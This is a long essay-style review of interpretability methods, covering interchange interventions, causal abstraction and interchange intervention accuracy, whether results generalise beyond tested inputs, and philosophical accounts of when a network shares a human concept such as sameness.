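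Each round of the test makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. A comparison counts towards a total, s, if the network's hidden states are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. After n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

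Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to find duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the counting algorithms. So the score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, at least in networks built to follow them.

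They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. The averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But it is weaker evidence about algorithms than the first experiment, because the families also differ in training and architecture, which could make their hidden states differ even if they solved the task the same way.

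The method can't identify the algorithm that two networks share, and the level of detail of the comparison depends on which components the researcher alters. It could still help test for a human concept if we knew one network's algorithm. For example, we could compare a trained network with one built to compute same(1,2) and same(3,4), and with others built to follow rival algorithms. A high score with the first network and low scores with the others would support the usual description without a search for an alignment map.

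### When two descriptions compete

A network can have several correct descriptions that don't conflict. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations often coexist in science because they answer different questions or leave out different details. They tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it. They then counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations proposed different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

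This criterion is too broad for our purposes. In the XOR network that we checked by hand, the second layer computes "at least one" and "not both" from the quantities in the first layer. The two algorithms correctly describe different stages of one calculation, and they would conflict only if somebody claimed that one of them included every step. The same is true of the coarser description of the hand-built hierarchical equality network, which includes only same(1,2).

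Sun and Toneva go further and argue that interpretations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail. Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical view that an explanation only has to help us predict and control a system. On that view, it doesn't matter if two explanations work equally well.

But some descriptions do conflict. "The unit responds to size" and "the unit responds to colour" predict different results for a small red digit, so they can't both be right. The hospital auditor's two labels, "the patient is safe" and "the monitors will stay quiet", conflict in the same way when a sensor falls off.

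## Whether a result holds beyond the tested inputs

Suppose a network receives readings from two thermometers and outputs whether the patient has a fever. It uses only the first thermometer, but the two agree in all the available records. Now consider an algorithm that reads the second thermometer, stores "fever" or "no fever", and outputs the stored value. If we match the algorithm's stored value to the place where the network stores its own, every swap between two records has the predicted effect. The algorithm passes the test even though it uses the wrong thermometer, and it starts making false predictions about the network when the second thermometer breaks.

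Testing more records of the same kind wouldn't help. If an algorithm passes every swap among inputs 1 to n, we can describe a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on input n + 1. For example, we could attach a serial number to each input and have the second network add one to its answer whenever the number is above n. The algorithm describes both networks perfectly on the first n inputs, so we can't tell from its success which network we have.

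One can reply to the serial-number example that every inference from tried cases to untried ones has this problem, and that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network with such a switch. This reply assumes that the network follows the same rule on new inputs as on old ones, which is often reasonable. The thermometer example is a problem even under that assumption. The fever network never changes its rule, but the algorithm misdescribed that rule from the start, and the records contained no case that would have shown the mistake.

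We could instead attach a condition to the algorithm, such as "the two thermometers agree". Its predictions are then correct whenever the condition holds, so we only have to assume that we can tell when it does. Such conditions are useful because networks often learn methods that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but not on inputs designed to make them fail, and the ordinary cases are still worth explaining. But the condition doesn't correct the algorithm's account of what causes the answer. The answer depends on the first thermometer even when both show the same temperature.

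A stricter definition would rule out the mistake. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) contrasts exact transformation, which assumes a fixed environment, with Beckers and Halpern's uniformity condition, which requires the description to hold in every possible environment. For a network without randomness, this means the description must hold on every possible input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish.

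### The hand-built network on other numbers

The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for hierarchical equality matches the usual algorithm exactly when the objects are 0s and 1s. Its formulas also accept any other numbers. The paper doesn't work out what happens then, but the calculation is short. The output is

y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99d − 0.99e)

where d and e are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, and any value above 0 means "no". On the input (0, 0.01, 0, 3), both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes". But d is 0.01 and e is 3, so y is 2.99 − 0.99 × 3.01 = 0.0101, and the network answers "no".

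If e is the larger difference, the expression inside the ReLU simplifies to 0.01e − 1.99d, which is positive when e is more than 199 times d. The network therefore gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

The description of this network can hold on every tested input and fail on a new one. If the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the network is right on all 1.6 billion inputs, and every swap between them has the predicted effect. If we also allow the number 200, the network gets (0, 1, 0, 200) wrong. If the objects are random decimals between 0 and 1, it fails on about 0.7% of inputs, so a test of 100 random inputs would miss the problem about half the time.

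The first layer still works, because d and e are 0 for matching pairs and above 0 for differing ones. The failure comes from the later layers, which respond to the size of a difference as well as its existence. With 0s and 1s, a difference can have only one size, so tests on those inputs can't separate the two responses. On all numbers, the network follows the rule "answer yes unless one difference is more than 199 times the other", which doesn't involve sameness.

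Changing the weight of 0.99 doesn't solve the problem. Raising it to 0.999 only moves the limit from 199 to 1,999, and with a weight of 1 the network answers "yes" even when only one pair matches.

### Price or numeral

In Wu and colleagues' study of Alpaca, the variable for "the price is above the lower limit" still worked when they changed the limits. But every amount was in dollars, so the network could equally well have stored "the item's numeral is larger than the lower limit's numeral". These two variables always have the same value when all the amounts are in the same unit. They come apart when the units differ, as in these examples with limits of 2 dollars and 5 dollars:

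| Item | Is the price above the lower limit? | Is the numeral above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars | yes | yes |
| 1 dollar | no | no |
| 3 cents | no | yes |

Suppose the base is the 4-dollar item and the source is the 3-cent item. Swapping the variable should change the answer from "yes" to "no" if it stores a comparison of prices, but leave the answer at "yes" if it stores a comparison of numerals. Asking the model about the 3-cent item without a swap would be a weaker test, because the model might answer correctly by handling cents separately, even if the variable found with dollars only compares numerals.

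Changing all the amounts to another currency doesn't separate price from numeral, because the prices and the numerals stay in the same order. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira is obviously incidental to the task of comparing numbers. That is true, but if the task is comparing numbers, the evidence doesn't support a label that mentions price.

### Predicting errors on changed prompts

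Changing the currency is still a good test of whether a variable found on one kind of prompt is useful on another. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a variable that causes a model's answers to familiar prompts can be used to predict when it will answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They used five tasks and worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

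Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Use DAS to find the variable's subspace, with training pairs made only from prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store the value in that subspace.
3. Insert this value into a number of the earlier prompts, one at a time.
4. Measure how reliably the model then gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. The more reliably it does so, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

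For example, if the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, the variable stores whether that name came first or second. If its value for the new prompt is "first", inserting that value into the model's run on an earlier prompt should make the model answer with the name that came first in the earlier prompt.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common ways of predicting errors. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token. Unlike the probe, counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

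The model got half of the test prompts right and half wrong. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The scores for confidence are the best from several versions of that method.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
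|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price question in lira instead of dollars | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names in the name task | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City facts in a template in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Distracting extra option in exam questions | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer passages in a task about withholding knowledge of Harry Potter | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

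Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and improved the average score by about 14% over earlier methods. The price question best shows why the causal variable is useful. On the original dollar prompts, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency was changed to lira, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while the score for counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. The probe seems to have learned signs of error specific to dollar prompts.

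However, the advantage on this task depends on how the researchers read the model's output. The score of 0.86 comes from extracting a "yes" or "no" from the text. A version that used the probabilities of the first 98 tokens of the reply scored 0.62 in lira, no better than confidence or the probe.

Another experiment varied the size of the change. The model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, its accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both predicted its errors with a score of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72% and the best score for confidence fell to 0.74, but the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

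These results are good evidence that a variable can remain useful outside the distribution on which researchers found it, but they don't show that it always has the right value there. We can only use the algorithm to predict what each swap should do if we know what value the variable should have on the new prompt. Huang and colleagues infer this value from either the prompt or the model's answer. Inferring it from the prompt can amount to working out the right answer in advance, while inferring it from the model's answer can miss a wrong value. For example, if the model stores "first" when it should store "second" and answers accordingly, inserting that value into other prompts has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts, so the method wrongly predicts that the model's answer is right.

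A high score on the original inputs isn't enough to identify the most useful variable either. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes their values easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the subspace that predicts errors better when two have similar IIAs.

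The chosen changes, such as typos, paraphrases and new names, leave the task the same. The lira prompts also put all three amounts in lira, so we couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether the variable compares prices or numerals.

Huang and colleagues also noticed a possible shortcut. If an item costs less than the lower limit, the model seems to answer "no" without checking the upper limit. An algorithm that always checks both limits would then describe the model on some prompts but not on others, even when all the amounts are in dollars.

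### Sorting inputs by how well an algorithm describes them

An average score of 80% could mean that an algorithm works moderately well on all inputs, or that it works perfectly on some and badly on the rest. In their 2021 experiment on sentence inference, Geiger and colleagues found the largest set of examples on which every swap worked, but they had no way to tell whether a new sentence belonged to it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a method for doing so.

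They first discard inputs the model gets wrong and find a candidate location for the variable. Then they draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Finding the largest fully connected group can take too long, so they start from well-connected points and add others as long as at least 98% of the pairs in the group remain connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

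One experiment tested this method on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to answer "yes" if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between symbols. The experiment deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place in the seventh layer where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The graph split the inputs into those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. Swaps worked well within each group but badly between them.

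This result would be expected if the location stored only C. When "A and B" is false for both inputs, the final answer is the same as C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "A and B" is true for both inputs, the answer is "yes" whatever C is. Swaps fail when C is false in the source and "A and B" is true for only one of the two inputs. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, this happens in 19% of pairs, which would give an IIA of 81%, close to the observed 78%.

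A middling score turned out to be a nearly perfect score for a different variable. Li and colleagues used this result to add "A and B" to the algorithm, then repeated the procedure and separated A from B. They conclude that the model computes "(A and B) or C" and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". A direct search for "A or C" would strengthen that conclusion.

In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct received ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?". The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right statement, then retrieves the name from it. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The algorithm worked when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and failed for the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found, by looking at each position separately, that it fails in the middle.

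The classifiers help predict which new inputs the algorithm applies to. On the unseen prompts selected by a classifier that used only the position of the statement, swaps had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. The IIA was 98% on those selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features from the model. The model's activations therefore contain information about when the algorithm applies that the position alone leaves out. However, the unseen prompts were of the same kind as the original ones, so these results don't show where the algorithm works on other kinds of prompt.

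A third test shows how this method can make a description look better than it is. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that stores the language people speak in a city. The IIA was only 14% overall, but about 98% when the base and source were both English-speaking cities or both Spanish-speaking ones. The language should stay the same in these pairs, so a swap that does nothing would score 100%. It would also score 100% in the logic task's group where "A and B" is true, since every answer there is "yes".

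Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general, because the language variable fails between languages. But as with any IIA, a high score within a group means little unless the group contains pairs whose predicted answer changes. The statements in Gemma's prompts meet this requirement, because the well-explained group includes questions about four different positions.

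### Using several algorithms at once

When one algorithm fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* develops this idea with GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers, x, y and z. DAS could find each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In between, it found x + y more accurately than the other partial sums, but none fitted perfectly. The researchers suggest that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

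A combined model assigns each input to the algorithm that best describes the network's computation on it. For instance, a combined model for adding x, y and z could add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is medium. Inputs that no algorithm describes well enough go to a trivial algorithm that computes the whole answer in one step. This algorithm is always accurate, but it doesn't show how the network computes the answer.

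The researchers measure a description's strength by the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm. Strength trades off against accuracy, because a stricter accuracy standard usually leaves more inputs unexplained.

In a second task, the network evaluates expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with only 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm they compared covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

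These percentages count inputs, but the accuracy requirement applies to swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. Suppose one algorithm covers half of the inputs and another covers a further quarter. Adding the second algorithm raises the share of inputs covered from 50% to 75%, but it raises the share of all possible swaps that fall within the same group only from 25% to 31%.

As in the 2021 experiment, the search groups inputs by which swaps succeeded, so with enough algorithms a combined model could fit almost any pattern of results after the fact. The model is more convincing if we can predict which inputs belong to each algorithm, then confirm the division on inputs not used in the search. The classifiers in Li and colleagues' method would be a natural way to do this.

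### What would extend a result

If an algorithm passes a fair test, we can expect similar success on new inputs and pairs drawn in the same way, within the test's margin of error. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a hospital whose new patients resemble those in its records could use the algorithm to predict most of what the system will do. The hospital should still state the conditions that held throughout the test, such as "the sensors are attached", and check that they still hold when the system is in use.

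Extending a result beyond those conditions requires evidence about what happens when they change. The most direct test is to separate things that always went together before, as the item that costs 3 cents separates price from numeral. It also helps to check that new inputs set the same internal variable as the old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an algorithm is a dependable guide to new cases only if the network can feed those cases into the algorithm. For example, when prices are in lira, the result of comparing the price with the lower limit must still reach the same subspace. If the network answers correctly through a different computation, the algorithm may still predict its answers, but swapping that variable will no longer have the predicted effects.

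We can sometimes learn more from the weights than from further tests. In the hand-built network, we used them to find the exact limit, 199, so we know whether the result holds for any number we might try. This is much harder for a language model with billions of weights, but even a partial analysis could help us choose which inputs to test next.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a more general reason for optimism, which is that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions. Some evidence suggests that networks begin to generalise when an algorithm replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. This makes it more likely that a simple algorithm will continue to describe a network on new inputs. But it doesn't show which simple algorithm will do so, because "neither difference is more than 199 times the other" is about as compact as "both pairs show the same relation".

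## From the same causal role to the same concept

Suppose a network trained on hierarchical equality passes every check so far. The alignment map is linear, arbitrary variables fail the same test, researchers have eliminated the plausible rivals, and the result holds for new objects. Someone who concludes that the network has the human concept of sameness is relying on an argument like this:

1. In every case tested, the network's variable had the value that the algorithm gives to same(1,2), and changing it had the predicted effect on the answer.
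2. So the two variables have the same causal role, at the algorithm's level of detail.
3. In the algorithm, same(1,2) expresses the human concept of sameness.
4. Two variables with the same causal role at this level of detail express the same concept.
5. So the network's variable expresses the human concept of sameness.

Better tests can support the step from 1 to 2, because it generalises from tested cases. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about concepts, so running more swaps of the same kind can't support them.

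### What the label adds

A researcher needs the algorithm's rules, but not the names of its variables, to calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If we rename same(1,2) "married", every swap gets the same score. Premise 3 therefore has to rest on the rule, "yes if objects 1 and 2 are equal", and on what the inputs stand for.

Several concepts may fit the same rule. If the objects are the numbers 0 and 1, two objects are equal exactly when their sum is even, so no swap can show which of these conditions a network uses. Adding the number 2 makes this possible, because 0 and 2 have an even sum but aren't equal. For other pairs of concepts, no added example would help. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no choice of triangles would show which idea a network's variable represents, even though a pupil can understand both without realising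 that they always occur together. A more detailed algorithm might show this, because it could include variables for the sides and the angles, and swaps could show which of them determine the original variable's value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs also already have content, for example that one input stands for a smiling face. Given this assumption, they argue, we can say that the variable represents sameness because of its place between the inputs and the output. The assumption is easier to grant for a child looking at faces than for a network that receives random vectors, which stand for objects only because the researchers assigned them that meaning.

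### How much of the role counts

Premise 4 fits best with conceptual role semantics, which *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) describes as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes the effects the representation would have in other circumstances, so interventions are the right kind of evidence for it. The role excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as a happy thought strengthening someone's immune system.

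The view is most convincing for words that we learn by using them. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" by solving problems that involve both, not from separate definitions. Understanding a logical word may take even less. Anyone who infers "p and q" from p and q, and p from "p and q", arguably understands "and". Sameness is also very abstract, so a supporter of premise 4 could say that a small algorithm captures all or most of the concept.

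But people do more with "same" than the algorithm does. If a is the same as b, and b is the same as c, they infer that a is the same as c. The algorithm for hierarchical equality can't make this inference, since it never compares objects 2 and 3. It also uses sameness three times, once for each pair and once to compare the results. A person presumably uses the same concept each time, but a network could use three unrelated circuits, and the usual interchange interventions wouldn't reveal this.

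Researchers could look for a shared code by taking the value of same(1,2) from the source and inserting it where the base stores same(3,4). This would work in the hand-built network, which uses the same formulas for both pairs. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could make the same comparison twice and store the results differently.

We then have to decide how much of a concept's role in people a network must share to have that concept. Block reports that critics of the theory argue there is no principled way to separate the inferences that give a word its meaning from those that reflect a person's beliefs. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about whether snakes are dangerous mean different things by "snake". By that standard, no network would share a human concept, and hardly any two people would share one either.

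Block gives several possible replies. Perhaps only the inferences that people find compelling without further reasons count, or only the patterns of use that explain all the others. Either reply would make premise 4 defensible for an algorithm that included everything that counts. But supporters of the view don't agree on what counts, which is why Block calls it a framework and not yet a theory. Until they agree, nobody can say whether an algorithm with two intermediate variables includes enough of the role.

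### Where a value comes from and what it is for

Even if two states play the same complete role inside their systems, they may not be the same concept. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes are filled with a different chemical that looks just like water. People there have thoughts with the same roles as our thoughts about water, but theirs are arguably about the other chemical.

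The same can happen with networks. Suppose we install two copies of a network that detects high temperatures, one reading a thermometer on a patient and the other a thermometer in a compost heap. Every swap has the same effect in both copies, but only the first has a variable about a patient's fever.

Block describes two ways for conceptual role theories to handle such cases. One adds a second component to meaning, for what a representation refers to. The other extends the role beyond the body to include the things that cause our thoughts and the things our actions affect. An interchange test covers only what happens between the network's input and its output, so it doesn't test reference or these outside causes and effects.

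Informational theories begin with the outside cause. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together lawfully. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished such information from representation, which requires that a state's role in a system depend on its content. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly points out that, unlike information in this sense, a representation can be false. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because only it has the function of showing temperature.

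Teleological theories explain this function by a system's history. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* summarises Nicholas Shea's version, in which part of a system represents a property if it carries information about that property and this helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made stable. Training can then affect what a network's variable represents, but two networks with identical weights would give identical results on every swap, even if one was trained and the other arose by chance.

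These theories can also disagree about what a single network represents, even though they agree about the result of every swap. Harding contrasts accounts like Karen Neander's, which emphasise how a system produces a representation, with accounts like Ruth Millikan's, which emphasise how the rest of the system uses it. The networks described earlier learned to judge the size of handwritten digits by their colour, because every large digit in training was red. If we show one of them a small red digit, its unit turns on. On an account that emphasises production, the unit could be correctly representing red, as it always has, and only the surroundings are unusual. On an account that emphasises use, the unit could be wrongly representing the digit as large, because the rest of the network needs the size to get the answer right.

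### Harding's three conditions

Harding uses three conditions that many of these theories share, without choosing between the theories. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use this information, and misrepresentation must be possible. She applies these conditions to one task at a time and develops ways to test for each condition.

She measures information by how much the activations reduce our uncertainty:

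I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property Z before we see the activations h, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty after we see them. If Z is whether the first two objects match, and they match in half of the inputs, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activations always reveal whether the objects match, they contain the whole bit. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations contain at least some of this information.

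To test whether a system uses the information its activations carry about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces that information without changing anything else about the activations. If the system was using the information, it should then perform worse. We don't know how later layers extract the information, so the intervention has to make the property harder to decode for every probe that could plausibly resemble those layers.

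An interchange intervention can give more specific evidence of use, because the algorithm predicts which answer the network should give, not just that it will do worse. A high score on a balanced set of pairs is also evidence of information, since the copied value has to differ between sources that match and sources that don't.

The evidence for misrepresentation is only partial. Inserting a wrong value shows what the network would do with it, but not whether the network's own values are ever wrong, because that depends on what they are supposed to represent. For example, the small red digit produces the same activation whether we call that activation a correct "red" or a mistaken "large".

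Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that representation doesn't require the third condition. Harding includes it partly because misrepresentation helps explain failure. But success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, and someone who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost.

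This is a fair objection to treating misrepresentation as a requirement. But even if something can be a representation without ever being wrong, we still need to know which cases would be errors to decide whether it means "red" or "large".

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a city map should help to explain journeys between any two points. He instead asks whether information about a property enables robust behaviour wherever that property is relevant. By this standard, a variable that compares objects only in the hierarchical equality task is a weak candidate for the concept of sameness.

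### Right 97% of the time

Suppose swaps of same(1,2) succeed 97% of the time. We could say either that the network has the concept of sameness and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it has a slightly different concept, such as "the same or nearly identical", and applies it without mistakes.

A score of 97% doesn't mean that the network is wrong about sameness in 3% of cases. Suppose same(1,2) and same(3,4) each have the wrong value for a share e of inputs, independently of each other, and the later layers always compare them correctly. A swap then fails only if exactly one of the two values is wrong:

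IIA = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

For an IIA of 97%, e is about 1.5%. But some failures may come from the later layers, or from states the network never normally enters. The choice between two concepts arises only when the network's variable itself has an unexpected value.

Suppose that every unexpected value is a "yes" for two nearly identical objects. If we write "the same or nearly identical" into the algorithm's rules, it correctly predicts the result of every swap. But if we always preferred the algorithm that fits better, we could not say that the network makes mistakes, as with the exception for one particular pair.

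Saul Kripke raised the same problem about people. In Block's version, one person mistakenly says that 57 + 65 is 5. Another person gives the same answer but is correct, because by "+" they mean a function that gives 5 for these two numbers and the usual sum for all others. Block mentions the reply that people are disposed to correct their mistakes, but also the worry that the two people could have all the same dispositions.

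A network's training history could settle some cases. If the training data labelled nearly identical objects "different" and the network still treats them as the same, each of these answers increased its loss, so they can count as errors under a theory that bases function on training. If the data labelled such objects "same", the network learned what training rewarded, and the broader concept fits better. If no such objects appeared in training, it would have rewarded both concepts equally, so the training history can't be used to choose between them.

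The pattern of failures can also suggest that a network has a different concept, if the failures fall within a clear boundary around nearly identical objects. Failures scattered among unrelated objects look more like errors. But people make systematic mistakes too. Someone who mistakes coyotes for dogs in poor light doesn't have the concept "dog or coyote", because a closer look would usually change their mind. A network that processes each input once gets a closer look only if researchers provide it.

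Another answer is that having a concept comes in degrees. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and so has learned addition only partly. This is a natural way to describe the 97% case without having to decide exactly when the network has the concept. But it leaves open which concept the network has partly learned, because a network that has mastered "the same or nearly identical" has also partly learned "the same".

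### Why a similar concept may not be enough

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similar meaning can't replace identical meaning, though many people would be satisfied with a network whose concept is very similar to ours. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if "dead" meant only something similar to what it does mean, "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still alive.

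Their objection is especially strong for explanations of behaviour. Any two things are similar in some respects and different in others, and the difference may be what matters to how someone acts. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, even though it is designed to be similar. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very like one without, but a person who notices the tiger will probably act differently.

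The hospital auditor has the same problem. "The monitors will stay quiet" and "the patient is safe" may agree in almost every case. But if the system chooses treatments by whether the monitors will stay quiet, it could fail a patient whose sensor has fallen off.

Small differences can also add up. If a judgement depends on ten variables, each right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 74% of the time. More generally, Fodor and Lepore argue that words with similar meanings need not combine into phrases with similar meanings. We understand "brown dog" because "brown" and "dog" mean the same there as they do elsewhere.

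Block thinks that similar meanings may nevertheless be enough for psychology, including for comparing people. Fodor and Lepore don't offer a usable standard of identity either, so they don't give us a stricter test for networks. They accept that philosophers have no satisfactory account of when two contents are the same, and set that problem aside. But they show that "the network has a very similar concept" is an incomplete claim until we say in what respect the two concepts are similar and in which cases they differ.

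### Sharing a topic

The views so far compare what two thinkers, or a person and a network, do with a concept. Schroeter and Schroeter reject this approach in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*. They regard a concept as a way of keeping track of a topic over time and between people. Two people who agree on almost nothing about Emmanuel Macron can still share the concept of him. They have to be thinking about the same person to disagree about him.

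On their account, two thoughts involve the same concept when the right mental and social links connect them. Within one person, something like a mental file collects everything the person takes to be about Macron. When we hear someone else use his name, we normally connect it to our own file without any reasoning, and it seems obvious that we are talking about the same person. But if you only suspect that a childhood friend called Emmanuel became the president, you still have two concepts, even if your suspicion is right.

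If this is correct, premise 4 is false, and the 97% score matters much less. A network could have exactly the right causal role without any connection to our way of keeping track of sameness. A network could also make many mistakes and still share the concept. The small network that compares random vectors has no plausible connection to our way of keeping track of sameness, because nobody communicates with it about sameness.

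A language model is a harder case because it learns from human texts and people correct it in words. Harding mentions Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that the tasks language models perform can make them members of the right sort of linguistic community. But Schroeter and Schroeter rely on how sameness of topic appears to a thinker, and they don't say what should replace this in a system that may have no point of view.

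Researchers could still test whether a model keeps track of a topic. For example, they could tell it that a colourless gas has leaked into the ward and check whether the variable labelled "safe" changes even though the monitors stay quiet. If the variable changes and later decisions follow the new value, the model can revise what it counts as safe when it gets new information, as people do.

On this account, people can share a concept even when their understanding differs greatly. This explains how an auditor and a doctor can argue about what safety requires. But it also means that sharing the concept guarantees little about behaviour. Even if the hospital's system shared our concept of safety in this sense, the auditor would still have to find out which treatments it classifies as safe.

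### Prediction as the standard

Geiger, Harding and Icard's answer suits the auditor's needs better. They judge claims about representations, like claims about algorithms, by how well those claims predict new cases and the effects of further learning. They think it makes sense to attribute a representation to a system only if it plays a central part in how the system generalises, at least when we want to predict unseen behaviour on a broad or vaguely defined task. For this, they add, we need to know how the system learns as well as the representation's causal role.

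We can investigate the 97% score by using both descriptions to predict the network's answers on new kinds of objects. If the network treats nearly identical sounds as the same, as it did nearly identical shapes, the broader concept lets us predict something new. We can also correct a few of its answers through further training. If correcting five pairs removes the problem for all nearly identical objects, it makes sense to say that the network had a general ability to compare objects and was making a correctable mistake. That description is much less useful if the network has to learn each exception separately.

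However, Kripke's problem arises again here. Further training might correct how a network applies its old concept, or it might replace that concept with a new one, and the improved answers would be the same in either case. Block asks whether conceptual role theories can distinguish correcting an old practice from changing to a new one, and the same question applies to retrained networks.

A second difficulty is that whether an explanation is good depends partly on our aims. One researcher may only need to predict a network's answers about familiar shapes, while another wants to know what happens with sounds, and they could reasonably prefer different descriptions of the network. This is no problem if they are choosing the more useful description, but it seems odd that whether a network has a concept should depend on who is asking. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that claims about representation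 are closely tied to our explanatory aims. The network's behavior in each case doesn't change with those aims, so the two researchers should at least be able to agree on all the predictions.

Prediction also can't distinguish labels that always lead to the same predictions. "Price" and "numeral" lead to different predictions when the units differ, but "equal sides" and "equal angles" never do, because any triangle that has one has the other.

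### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, starts from a deliberately modest account of concepts as fairly stable but revisable representations that have at least some meaning and help to explain what people and animals can do. He suggests the term "functional concept proxy" for something that is not a concept but plays all the same causal roles as one in one set of tasks, and fails to do so in some task outside that set.

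For example, a network's variable might do everything that sameness does in hierarchical equality but be of no use in sorting objects. The variable would then be a proxy for sameness relative to the first task. Including the task in the claim helps prevent readers from mistaking success on hierarchical equality for a general grasp of sameness. A proxy also isn't always inferior. Boge thinks networks may develop proxies for useful features that no human has a concept of yet, and so succeed where we fail.

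Boge has two reasons for doubting that present networks have real concepts. First, concepts may sometimes depend on consciousness, for instance when we imagine a triangle and work something out from the image. Second, and he relies on this more, people can keep connecting a concept to others. A student may at first know only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and later connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that training a network to reduce a single loss function can produce this flexibility.

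The argument about training is weaker for language models. Harding points out that they go through several stages of training with different objectives. Even one objective could reward learning many connections, since predicting the next word in a biology textbook may require relating epigenetics to diabetes. Boge himself expects that attributing real concepts to networks could become easier to defend with systems that take in several kinds of input. Freiesleben already thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with some that people don't use.

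The definition may also be too generous. When a referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers built it that way. He gave a similar answer about a simple statistical formula with a term for socio-economic status. He thinks deep networks differ because they can develop proxies for themselves. That difference in origin is interesting, but if a door can have a proxy, having one shows very little sophistication.

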